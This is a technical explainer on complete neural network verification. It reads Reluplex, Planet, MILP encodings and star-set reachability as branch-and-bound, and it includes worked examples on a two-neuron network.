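# Branch-and-bound as a common framework for complete neural network verifiers

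## The verification problem and the branch-and-bound loop

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property on every input in some region, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. Given enough time, a *complete verifier* returns either a proof or a *counterexample* for every query in its class. A counterexample is an input in the region on which the network violates the property. An *incomplete verifier* also produces valid proofs, but it may return "unknown". Most complete verifiers use some form of *branch-and-bound*, a method from mathematical optimisation that computes a bound on the worst case, splits the problem if the bound is too loose to settle it, and repeats on the parts.

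### The query

A query consists of a network f, a box of allowed inputs (a lower and an upper limit for each input) and a property of the output, written as linear inequalities. The usual example is the robustness of an image classifier. The box contains every image that differs from a correctly classified image by at most ε in each pixel, and the verifier must determine whether the correct label keeps the highest score on all of them. Networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions lead to queries of the same form, with sensor readings in place of pixels.

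Before 2020 each verifier had its own file format, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). The field's annual competition now uses standard formats, ONNX for the network and VNNLIB for the specification (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A specification lists the conditions that a counterexample would meet, so "sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and "unsat" means that the property holds.

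Each of these queries can be reduced to checking whether the minimum of a single output is above zero. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* by adding layers to the network. If the property is c·y > b for an output vector y, they append a layer that computes c·y − b. If several such inequalities must all hold, the new output is the smallest of these differences, and if only one must hold, it is the largest. For robustness, the new output is the smallest difference between the score of the correct label and the score of any other. Computing maxima and minima requires no new kind of neuron, because max(p, q) = q + max(0, p − q). Bollig (2026) uses this identity in a small example network in *Verification of Neural Networks*.

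In this canonical form, the property holds if the output is positive on the whole box. The output's true minimum over the box is the *margin*, the amount by which the property holds. If the minimum is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Rewriting queries in this form lets one procedure handle all of them, though it doesn't make any of them easier to solve.

### ReLUs and the cost of an exact answer

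A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to get its *pre-activation* z, and applies an activation function to z. The most common activation function is the *ReLU*, max(0, z). A ReLU is *inactive* when z is negative, and outputs 0. Otherwise it is *active* and outputs z.

If two inputs put each ReLU in the same phase, the network applies the same linear function to both. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and the inputs for each piece form a polyhedron, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues explain in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2025). Minimising the output over one piece is a linear program (LP), a linear objective under linear inequalities, which can be solved in polynomial time. However, there can be too many pieces to solve an LP for each one.

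Many ReLUs do not add to the number of LPs. Suppose the verifier has *intermediate bounds*, which are limits l ≤ z ≤ u on the pre-activation z of each hidden neuron that hold for every input in the box. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the neuron is *stable*, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is *unstable*, because the bounds do not determine its phase. With k unstable ReLUs there are up to 2^k combinations of phases, each with its own LP. That is up to about a million LPs for 20 unstable ReLUs and about 10^90 for 300.

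No known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case. The query is NP-complete, which means that a suitable certificate for a counterexample can be checked quickly, but a polynomial-time algorithm for every query would also yield one for many other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Katz and colleagues announced this result in the 2017 paper that introduced the solver Reluplex. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

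To show that verification is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, but they did not show that whenever a counterexample exists, one exists with only polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange use the ReLU phases instead, which take one bit per ReLU. Once the phases are fixed, an LP finds a matching input or shows that there is none. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the phases rather than the input values, and a query takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant.

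The other half turns a logic puzzle into a network. The problem 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals (a variable or its negation) to be true. Sälzer and Lange give each variable an input x between 0 and 1 and compute

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½),

which reaches ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. From the sum of these terms they subtract, for each clause, max(0, 1 − the sum of its three literals), where a negated variable counts as 1 − x. On inputs of 0 and 1 this penalty is zero when the clause is true and one when it is false. The total can never exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 exactly when the inputs spell out a satisfying assignment. Subtract the total from n/2 and the puzzle is in canonical form: the minimum is above zero if and only if no assignment works. The network needs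 a single hidden layer. (Katz and colleagues had used a similar device to force inputs towards 0 or 1, but theirs also accepted every value in between.)

Restricting the network's shape does little to make verification easier. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for deep networks with one input and four neurons per layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any constant factor is also NP-hard. So unless P = NP, any polynomial-time bound must be loose on some networks.

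### Three ways to bound the output

A *relaxation* is an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. Its minimum is never above the true minimum, so it is a valid lower bound. If that bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the point that attains it may be one that the real network cannot produce, so the query remains undecided and an incomplete verifier stops without an answer.

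The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron forward through the layers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b then gives

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

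where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. To pass a ReLU, apply it to both ends of the interval. The cost is about that of running the network twice. The weakness is that each neuron gets its own interval and every connection between neurons drops out: two neurons that can never be large at the same time still count as if they could.

The *triangle relaxation* keeps the connections and loosens only the ReLUs. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced it with the solver Planet, and some papers call it the Planet relaxation. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z and output h, it replaces h = max(0, z) by three inequalities:

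h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

They enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the bent graph of the ReLU between l and u. All other constraints are already linear, so minimising the output is now an LP. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the relaxation allows anything up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.75 for l = −1 and u = 3. The error shrinks as either limit approaches zero and vanishes once the neuron is stable, so good intermediate bounds matter. Ehlers starts with limits from interval arithmetic, then tightens them by solving two further LPs per neuron, one for the smallest value and one for the largest. This makes the triangles thinner but requires a great many LPs on a large network.

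*Linear bound propagation* avoids the LP solver. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, presented the version known as CROWN. Each unstable ReLU gets one line above it and one below:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. For a lower bound on the output, the method starts at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of ReLUs, and works backwards. A ReLU with a positive weight gives way to its lower line, since that can only make the sum smaller, and a ReLU with a negative weight gives way to its upper line for the same reason. The result is linear in the pre-activations, hence in the outputs of the layer before, and the step repeats until only the inputs remain:

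f(x) ≥ g·x + d for every x in the box.

For a box with centre m and half-width r_i in dimension i, the minimum of the right-hand side has the closed form g·m + d − Σ|g_i|r_i. Applying the same procedure to hidden neurons instead of the output gives the intermediate bounds, layer by layer.

With the same intermediate bounds, the LP is at least as tight as this, because both lines follow from the triangle's three inequalities. But a backward pass consists of matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. The slope α is a free parameter that recent verifiers adjust to raise the bound, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes.

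In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) spent more than 22 CPU-years testing how far better relaxations of this sort could go without splitting. They brought the LP-based methods of the time into one framework and solved its best relaxation exactly for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between what the fast methods could prove and what attacks could break. This result applies to one class of relaxations and does not limit verification in general. Splitting gets around it because the same relaxation has less error on a smaller box or with some phases fixed.

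### The loop

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published branch-and-bound in 1960 as an algorithm for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. The algorithm solves the problem without the whole-number requirement, which gives a bound on the optimum, and then branches on a variable whose value is fractional. In the present-day form, if x comes out as 2.5, one branch requires x ≤ 2 and the other x ≥ 3. The name "branch and bound" dates from 1963. Cook (2012), in *Markowitz and Manne + Eastman + Land and Doig = Branch and Bound*, also credits Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne, who set out the components in 1957, and Willard Eastman, whose 1958 thesis contained a full algorithm for the travelling salesman problem.

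A verifier splits on a ReLU whose phase is undecided, rather than on a fractional variable, or it splits the input box. A *subproblem* is the original query restricted by the splits made so far. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines it as a pair consisting of a part of the input box and a set of fixed ReLU phases. The first subproblem, the whole box with no phase fixed, is the root of a search tree, and each split adds branches below a node.

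Bunel and colleagues give the generic algorithm. It keeps a list of open subproblems, each with its lower bound, and the lowest output found so far on any actual input, which is an upper bound on the minimum. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Pick a subproblem from the list.
2. Split it into parts that together cover it, so that no input gets lost.
3. Bound each part from below with a relaxation.
4. Bound each part from above by running the network on an input inside it. Any input will do, but a low output is more useful. Bunel and colleagues take random samples or the input at which the relaxation has its minimum; *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a search that follows the gradient.
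5. Prune: discard every subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the best upper bound, because the minimum cannot lie there.
6. Stop if the smallest lower bound on the list is within a chosen tolerance of the best upper bound. Otherwise return to step 1.

This version finds the minimum, up to the tolerance. A verifier needs only the minimum's sign, so it can skip much of this work. It sets the upper bound to zero from the start and prunes a subproblem as soon as its lower bound is positive. Full minimisation would keep refining the region around the lowest point long after the sign was clear. If the search finds an input with a negative output, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample. If the list of subproblems empties first, the property holds, because the pruned parts cover the whole box.

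The verifier can also apply the lower bound as a yes-or-no test. It adds the constraint that the output is at most zero and checks whether the relaxation still has a solution. If there is none, it prunes the subproblem. If there is one, the subproblem may or may not contain a counterexample, so the verifier splits it again. Solvers that come from logic work this way. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) uses the correspondence between this test and the lower bound to interpret Reluplex and Planet as branch-and-bound.

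The loop leaves four choices open, and together they define a verifier:

- the split: an *input split* cuts the box in two along one dimension, while a *ReLU split* fixes one unstable ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other;
- the *branching heuristic*, the rule that chooses which dimension or which ReLU to split;
- the bound, including how much effort goes into new intermediate bounds after each split;
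- the search order, which decides what to pick next.

They affect how long the answer takes and, for some kinds of split, whether the list is certain to run empty. They don't affect whether an answer is correct, provided that the splits cover everything and the bounds are valid. They also depend on each other. A tighter bound prunes earlier but takes longer to compute at every node, so a verifier with a loose, fast bound can finish sooner even if its tree is many times larger. Because subproblems are independent, a graphics processor can bound many at once. *Closing the Loop* describes this arrangement, combined with a form of linear bound propagation named β-CROWN, as the basis of state-of-the-art complete verifiers.

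### A network with two hidden neurons

Bunel and colleagues illustrate the method on a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

a = max(0, x1 + x2), b = max(0, −x1 − x2), y = −a − b.

The property is y > −5. In canonical form the output is y + 5, and the verifier checks whether its minimum is above zero.

The exact minimum of y is easy to find here. The two pre-activations are x1 + x2 and its negative, so at most one of them is positive, and a + b equals |x1 + x2|. Its maximum on the box is 4, reached at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The minimum of y is therefore −4, and the property holds with a margin of 1.

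Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound. Both inputs have centre 0 and radius 2, so each pre-activation has centre 0 and radius 2 + 2 = 4 and lies between −4 and 4. Both ReLUs are therefore unstable. After the ReLUs, a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and y lies between −8 and 0. Reaching −8 would require a = 4 and b = 4 on the same input, which is impossible, but interval arithmetic cannot rule it out because it bounds a and b separately.

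For the canonical output y + 5, the lower bound at the root is −3. The best upper bound obtainable by evaluating an input is 1, at one of the two corners. Zero lies between these bounds, so the root is undecided. The lower bound is too low for a proof, and no counterexample exists. A verifier limited to interval arithmetic must now split, but one whose bound accounts for the relationship between a and b may not have to.

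## Reluplex, Planet and mixed-integer solvers read as branch-and-bound

The complete verifiers of 2017 came from two research communities with different vocabularies. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) sorted them into MILP solvers and solvers for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT). An SMT solver looks for values that make a logical formula true, where the formula contains arithmetic statements such as linear inequalities. Reluplex and Planet fall in the SMT group, and papers still describe them that way. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) introduces Reluplex as an SMT solver that extends the simplex method.

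In 2018 Bunel and colleagues argued that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of branch-and-bound, and in 2020 they developed the argument further, starting from the MILP encoding. They identified the components of branch-and-bound in each solver, including how it splits the problem and the order in which it searches. Verifiers that run linear bound propagation on graphics processors have since overtaken Reluplex, Planet and MILP solvers.

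### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for LPs, keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the linear equations, but some may lie outside their limits. Each step moves one such variable back within its limits and adjusts others to keep the equations true, which may push another variable out. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable can move within its own limits to bring it back, the constraints cannot all be satisfied.

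Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended this tolerance for temporary errors to ReLUs. Each ReLU gets two variables, its pre-activation z and its output h, and for a while h may differ from max(0, z). The solver then works as follows:

1. Use simplex steps to bring every variable within its limits, ignoring the ReLUs that are still undecided. If this is impossible, the subproblem contains no counterexample.
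2. If every ReLU happens to satisfy h = max(0, z), stop. The current values describe a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, repair one ReLU by changing h to fit z or z to fit h, and go back to step 1.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split on it.

The threshold of five came from trial and error. Some threshold is necessary, because repairs can undo one another forever.

Many queries need no split. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network whose single input x feeds two ReLUs, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and whose output is their sum. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0. Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5 and, to keep the equations true, also raises the first ReLU's output h to 0.5. That ReLU's pre-activation z is still 0, so Reluplex repairs the mismatch by setting z to 0.5. Simplex steps then move x to 0.5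 and the other pre-activation to −0.5. Both ReLUs are now consistent, so the search ends.

In the branch-and-bound reading, step 1 is the lower bound in its yes-or-no form. Step 3 is the search for a good upper bound, since a successful repair produces an actual input with a bad output. Step 4 is a ReLU split, and the repair count is the branching heuristic. Bunel and colleagues write the relaxation behind step 1 as

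h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u.

The first two inequalities also belong to the triangle relaxation. The third is much weaker than the triangle's sloping upper edge because it lets h reach u for any z. For l = −1 and u = 3, the three inequalities allow a neuron with pre-activation −1 to output 3, although its true output is 0. The region they permit in this example has five times the area of the triangle.

### Planet: choose the phases

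Planet starts from the phases instead of the values. Ehlers built it around MiniSat, a solver for *satisfiability* (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses. Each ReLU has one Boolean variable for its active phase and one for its inactive phase, and clauses require exactly one of them to be true. MiniSat assigns phases one at a time and backtracks when an assignment fails.

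Before each new decision, Planet checks whether the triangle relaxation, which is an LP, has a solution under the phases chosen so far, and abandons that combination of phases if it doesn't. Once every ReLU has a phase, the LP is exact, so any solution is a counterexample.

After each decision, Planet also propagates the neurons' bounds through the network. If a bound now forces another ReLU into one phase, Planet fixes that phase without a split. This propagation takes time proportional to the size of the network, which is far less than solving an LP takes.

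Ehlers's Planet algorithm leaves the choice of which ReLU to split to MiniSat's rule for selecting variables, so Bunel and colleagues are not quite right that it has no heuristic for this choice. MiniSat's rule was designed for logical formulas and does not depend on how far a split would raise the bound. Planet also lacks anything like Reluplex's repairs, so it cannot return a counterexample before it has a complete set of phases. The effect is visible in the 2020 experiments of Bunel and colleagues, where Planet solved none of the collision-avoidance queries that had a counterexample.

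### Binary variables and the triangle

The third approach hands the whole query to a general MILP solver. A binary variable δ records the phase of each unstable ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues replace h = max(0, z), with known limits l < 0 < u, by

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting δ = 0 gives the inactive phase, where the third inequality forces h to 0 and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Setting δ = 1 gives the active phase, where the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and the first inequality then requires z ≥ 0. In each phase, the remaining inequality holds anyway because its constant is large enough. The name "big-M encoding" comes from these constants, which older versions often wrote as a single large number M.

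MILP solvers are branch-and-bound programs already, so the only open question is which relaxation they use. The standard one drops the whole-number requirement and lets δ take any value from 0 to 1. For a given z, h must then stay below both uδ and z − l(1 − δ). The first limit rises with δ and the second falls, since l is negative. The largest possible h is therefore at the point where they meet:

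uδ = z − l(1 − δ), which gives δ = (z − l)/(u − l).

This value always lies between 0 and 1, because z lies between l and u. Substituting it into h ≤ uδ gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper edge of the triangle. The other two edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, were there from the start. Conversely, any point of the triangle satisfies the relaxed encoding with this choice of δ. Each δ appears only in the constraints of its own ReLU, so the elimination works for all ReLUs at once, and the relaxed MILP has exactly the same minimum as Planet's LP with the same limits. For l = −1, u = 3 and z = 0, the calculation gives δ = ¼ and the triangle's limit of 0.75.

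Tjeng and colleagues mention this equivalence in a footnote. Bunel and colleagues prove it in an appendix. They also identify the triangle as the lowest level of the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly tight relaxations for integer programs. Higher levels would constrain groups of ReLUs together instead of one at a time.

The equivalence depends on using separate limits l and u. Several earlier MILP verifiers instead used −M and M, with M = max(−l, u), which turns the upper edge into h ≤ (z + M)/2. In the same example M is 3, so at z = 0 the relaxation allows h to reach 1.5, twice the maximum with separate limits.

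The three solvers can now go side by side.

| Component | Reluplex | Planet | MILP encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | ReLU split | ReLU split | ReLU split, by fixing δ at 0 or 1 |
| Branching heuristic | the ReLU that has needed five repairs | the SAT solver's rule for choosing variables | the MILP solver's own rule |
| Lower bound | LP with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u | LP with the triangle relaxation | the same LP as Planet, plus any further constraints the solver derives |
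| Search for a counterexample | repair of inconsistent ReLUs | none until all phases are fixed | the MILP solver's own methods |
| Search order | depth-first, with no known priority | depth-first, with backtracking | the MILP solver's own order |

Reluplex, Planet and mixed-integer solvers all use the same kind of split, and none of them splits the input box. This was one of the first gaps that Bunel and colleagues set out to fill.

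### The relaxations on the two-neuron network

The small network from the previous section, with output y = −a − b and property y > −5, shows how much the bound matters. If s = x1 + x2, then a = max(0, s) and b = max(0, −s).

Reluplex's relaxation caps a and b at 4 each, whatever the value of s, so both can be 4 at once. The lower bound on y is therefore −8, no better than interval arithmetic. A counterexample only requires y to reach −5, so the relaxation cannot rule one out.

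Bunel and colleagues trace the first steps of a run. Simplex steps set a = 1 and b = 4 to bring y down to −5. A repair then raises b's pre-activation to 4 to match its output. Further simplex steps restore the equations by moving both inputs to −2, which makes a's pre-activation −4 while a is still 1. The next repair would have to fix this mismatch. No sequence of repairs can succeed, because no counterexample exists.

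One split on a is enough to prove that y cannot reach −5. If a is inactive, then a = 0 and y = −b, which is at least −4. If a is active, s cannot be negative, so b = 0 and y = −a, which is also at least −4.

The triangle relaxation needs no split. With l = −4 and u = 4, its upper edges are

a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−s + 4)/2.

Adding the limits on a and b cancels s and leaves a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, which is the true minimum. The relaxation is exact, even though it treats each ReLU separately, because a larger limit on a always comes with a smaller limit on b. Planet and a MILP solver that uses these limits can therefore both stop at the root.

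The 2020 paper by Bunel and colleagues instead reports that Planet refines the bounds on y to −3 and 5 at this step. The lower bound of −3 cannot be correct, because the input (2, 2) gives y = −4. Interval arithmetic gives exactly these two numbers for y + 5, the output in canonical form, so the two versions of the output may have been mixed up. The paper's conclusion that Planet proves the property without entering its main loop still holds with the correct bound of −4.

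The MILP result depends on well-chosen constants. If the encoding used M = 100 for both neurons, the upper edges would be (s + 100)/2 and (−s + 100)/2, and the lower bound on y would fall to −100. The query could then no longer be settled at the root, even with the same network, split and solver.

### Which component makes a solver slow

This sensitivity helps explain two results from 2017 that seem to disagree. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial LP and MILP solver, on eight simple queries about collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex solved all eight. Gurobi solved three within about a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five, which were the queries where it had to split, according to its logs. Tjeng and colleagues, however, reported that their MILP verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest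 change that makes an image classifier err.

These results conflict on whether SMT or MILP is the better technology. Comparing the solvers' components suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the MILP encodings differed. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi an encoding in which M was "a very large positive constant", while Tjeng and colleagues computed separate, tight limits for each neuron. The networks and tasks also differed, so the encoding may not account for the whole reversal.

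Ehlers ran a cleaner test on 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were both too slow to be practical on the plain encodings. Ehlers then changed only the relaxation, by adding the triangle constraints, with refined limits, to each solver's input. Yices improved but stayed slower than Planet, whereas Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

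Tjeng and colleagues changed one component of their method at a time, testing it on a robustly trained classifier of handwritten digits with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. The full method explored an average of 1.91 nodes per image and took 3.5 seconds. For at least half of the images, it explored none. When they computed the neurons' bounds over all valid images and only afterwards restricted the input to the box around the given image, the averages rose to 650 nodes and 58 seconds. The looser bounds left more ReLUs unstable and weakened the relaxation of each one.

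Bunel and colleagues used the same approach to design new verifiers. One keeps Planet's kind of split and its triangle relaxation but recomputes the intermediate bounds after every split, and it clearly outperformed Planet on the collision-avoidance networks. They note that Reluplex and Planet ran on the free LP solver GLPK, while the new verifiers ran on Gurobi, which may be faster. Some of the gap could therefore come from the LP solver, which isn't one of the framework's components. Comparisons among their own variants don't have this problem because they all use Gurobi.

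### What the reading leaves out

Reluplex's repair procedure fits the branch-and-bound framework least well. An anonymous reviewer of the 2018 paper by Bunel and colleagues observed that a solver which keeps changing a complete assignment to satisfy more constraints is doing *local search*. Optimisation researchers class local search separately from branch-and-bound, and the reviewer doubted that it fitted naturally into that framework.

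Bunel and colleagues can answer that the repairs take place inside a node. Local search alone can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists. Reluplex proves this by finding contradictions in the linear constraints, over a set of splits that covers every case. This answer holds up for correctness but is less satisfying as an account of where the computation happens, because a query such as the one-input example above involves no branching or pruning.

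Reading Reluplex as branch-and-bound also understates how much it can deduce without a split. Besides its relaxation, the solver has rules that derive new bounds from the equations, and these rules can use the property. In the two-neuron network, a counterexample requires a + b ≥ 5. Since b is at most 4, a must be at least 1. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so a's pre-activation is also at least 1. The same argument applies to b. But the two pre-activations are s and −s, which cannot both be positive. These deductions prove the property without a split, even though the relaxation alone gives only −8. Whether a run finds them depends on which equations the solver has when it applies the rules. Katz and colleagues found such deductions very useful in practice. On the collision-avoidance networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others.

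MILP verifiers do much of their work even earlier, in a *presolve* phase before the search begins. Tjeng and colleagues first bound each neuron by interval arithmetic, then solve LPs only for neurons that are still unstable. They also drop any output label that can never have the highest score. In their experiment on handwritten digits, computing bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds spent per image, on average. When they skipped interval arithmetic and used LPs from the start, this phase took more than twice as long, while the number of search nodes stayed the same. All this could be counted as bounding the root node, but an analysis of the search tree alone would miss almost all of the running time.

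The generic loop also has no step for passing information between subproblems. Reluplex and Planet both do this by *conflict analysis*, which identifies the splits responsible when a branch fails. If Reluplex has made eight nested splits and the contradiction stems from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once. Planet records the responsible phases as a new clause that excludes their combination from the rest of the search. Bunel and colleagues mention conflict analysis as an additional form of pruning, but their algorithm discards a subproblem based only on its own bound.

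Rounding errors can also make a solver's result depend on whether it minimises the output or checks whether the output can be zero or less, although the two are equivalent in exact arithmetic. In the 2020 experiments on Ehlers's vehicle-collision queries, MILP versions that used the yes-or-no check stopped as soon as they found a solution with an output of zero. Because of the large constants in the encoding, some of those solutions were not real counterexamples. The version that minimised the output, and stopped only at a negative value, answered every query correctly. Reluplex also uses floating-point numbers for speed. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds its equations if the error is too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

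### Whether the label is too broad

One possible objection is that the framework fits almost any solver that works by cases. Katz and colleagues describe a naive method that splits every ReLU before solving any LP, and note that Reluplex's rules can imitate it. This method is also branch-and-bound, though its bound prunes nothing until every ReLU has been split. If the definition includes it, we learn little from calling a solver branch-and-bound except that it divides the problem and checks the parts. Anything that doesn't look like splitting or bounding, such as repair, can be classed as a heuristic for the upper bound. The reviewer who raised the point about local search also noted that the algorithm was standard in optimisation and that the novelty was in applying it to verification.

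Bunel and colleagues argue that the framework is useful because, once two solvers are described in terms of the same parts, a researcher can swap one part and measure the effect. They combined Planet's relaxation with input splits, better branching heuristics and fresh intermediate bounds, and report a speed-up of almost two orders of magnitude over earlier solvers on some problems. Another reviewer of the 2018 paper found this argument persuasive and expected the framework to lead to more efficient algorithms.

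Classifying Reluplex as branch-and-bound is not enough to predict its speed, but the framework is still useful for comparing its relaxation with Planet's. Because Reluplex's relaxation has a looser upper limit, we can predict that it will need more splits than Planet unless its other deductions make up the difference. An experiment can test this.

The general form also covers networks that the original solvers could not handle. Reluplex, Planet and the MILP encoding all require piecewise-linear activation functions, because each split selects one linear piece. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no such pieces, but branch-and-bound still works if some method can bound the network's output over a box of inputs, because the verifier can split the box instead.

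## Star-set reachability and the tools of recent competitions

Reachability analysis comes from control engineering, where it is used to find every state a system can reach from a set of starting states. For a neural network, the method propagates the whole input box through the layers and checks whether the resulting output set contains a violation. In its basic form, it never computes a bound on the output, but it splits the set in two at each unstable ReLU, and the pieces form the same kind of tree as the ReLU splits of Planet or a MILP solver.

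### Star sets

A *star set* represents a set of points as the linear image of a polytope. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, write it as

x = c + Gα, for all α in P,

where c is a fixed point, G is a matrix and P is a polytope defined by linear inequalities on the coefficients α. For the input box, c is zero, G is the identity matrix and P is the box itself, so α is simply the input.

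A layer with weights W and constants b changes c to Wc + b and G to WG but leaves P unchanged, so the step takes only two matrix products. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this with polytopes stored directly as inequalities, for which the same step is slower. Adding a condition d·x ≤ e to a star set changes only P, which gains the inequality (dG)α ≤ e − d·c. P still describes the inputs that lead to the set, however many layers the set has passed through.

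If P is a box with every coefficient between −1 and 1, the star set is a *zonotope*. The smallest value of v·x on a zonotope has a closed form, v·c − Σ|v·g_i|, where the g_i are the columns of G. Finding it on a general star set requires solving an LP. Zonotopes are therefore faster to work with, but cutting one in two generally leaves shapes that are not zonotopes, so an exact ReLU split needs star sets.

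Bak and colleagues process the ReLUs in layer order, one neuron at a time. For each neuron, they find which signs its pre-activation z can take over the current star set. If z is never negative, they leave the set unchanged. If z is never positive, they set the neuron's entry in c and its row in G to zero. If both signs occur, they perform a ReLU split. They copy the star set, add z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other, and zero the neuron's entry and row in the second copy. After a star set has passed the last layer, they solve an LP to check whether it contains a violation.

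The two-neuron network from the previous sections illustrates the procedure. It has a = max(0, x1 + x2) and b = max(0, −x1 − x2), with both inputs between −2 and 2. After the first linear layer, c is still zero, G has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and P is the square.

The pre-activation of a is α1 + α2, which ranges from −4 to 4, so the algorithm cuts the square along its diagonal α1 + α2 = 0. G stays the same for the triangle with the corner (2, 2), and its first row becomes (0, 0) for the triangle with the corner (−2, −2).

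Neuron b now needs no split, because its pre-activation is never positive on the first triangle and never negative on the second. This leaves two pieces instead of the four that two ReLUs could produce. In the plane of a and b, one piece is the segment from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and the other is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 4). Their union is an L, which is not convex, so no single star set could represent it. The output y = −a − b lies between −4 and 0 on both pieces, so the property y > −5 holds.

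If the property were y > −3, it would fail, and the algorithm could return more than one counterexample. On the first piece, a violation requires α1 + α2 ≥ 3. Adding this inequality shrinks P to the triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 2). That triangle and its mirror image contain every input that violates the property.

### Enumerating every piece or discarding pieces early

NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, has an exact mode that works in this way. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that it was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks known as ACAS Xu. NNV also has an approximate mode, which keeps a single star set. At an unstable ReLU, this mode adds a new coefficient for the neuron's output, restricted by the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation, instead of cutting the set. In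 the example, this gives the filled triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), which contains the L. A third mode allows an even looser set. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) explains that each looser set contains the tighter ones, so a proof on any of them is valid.

The exact mode branches but does almost no bounding. Its sign checks give exact intermediate bounds on each piece, but before the last layer it never checks whether a piece can still violate the property. The tree therefore has one leaf for every combination of phases that occurs in the box, so a property with a wide margin takes about as long to prove as one that barely holds. The mode also has no branching heuristic, because the layer order fixes the next split.

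This is branch-and-bound only in a loose sense, since all the pruning happens at the leaves. Unlike a search for the minimum, the exact mode can produce the complete set of counterexamples, and its final star sets can be reused for any other query about the same box and network.

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes exponential growth in output sets as a challenge for reachability tools, and notes that a method using over-approximations can still be complete if it also searches. The verifier nnenum, from Stony Brook University, combines over-approximation with search. It first computes a fast over-approximation of a piece's possible outputs. If that contains no violation, nnenum discards the piece; otherwise it splits a ReLU to refine the analysis. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP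 2022)* (2022), nnenum over-approximates with three types of zonotope and with star sets that use the triangle relaxation. Since the triangle relaxation settles the two-neuron example at the root, nnenum could stop there without splitting.

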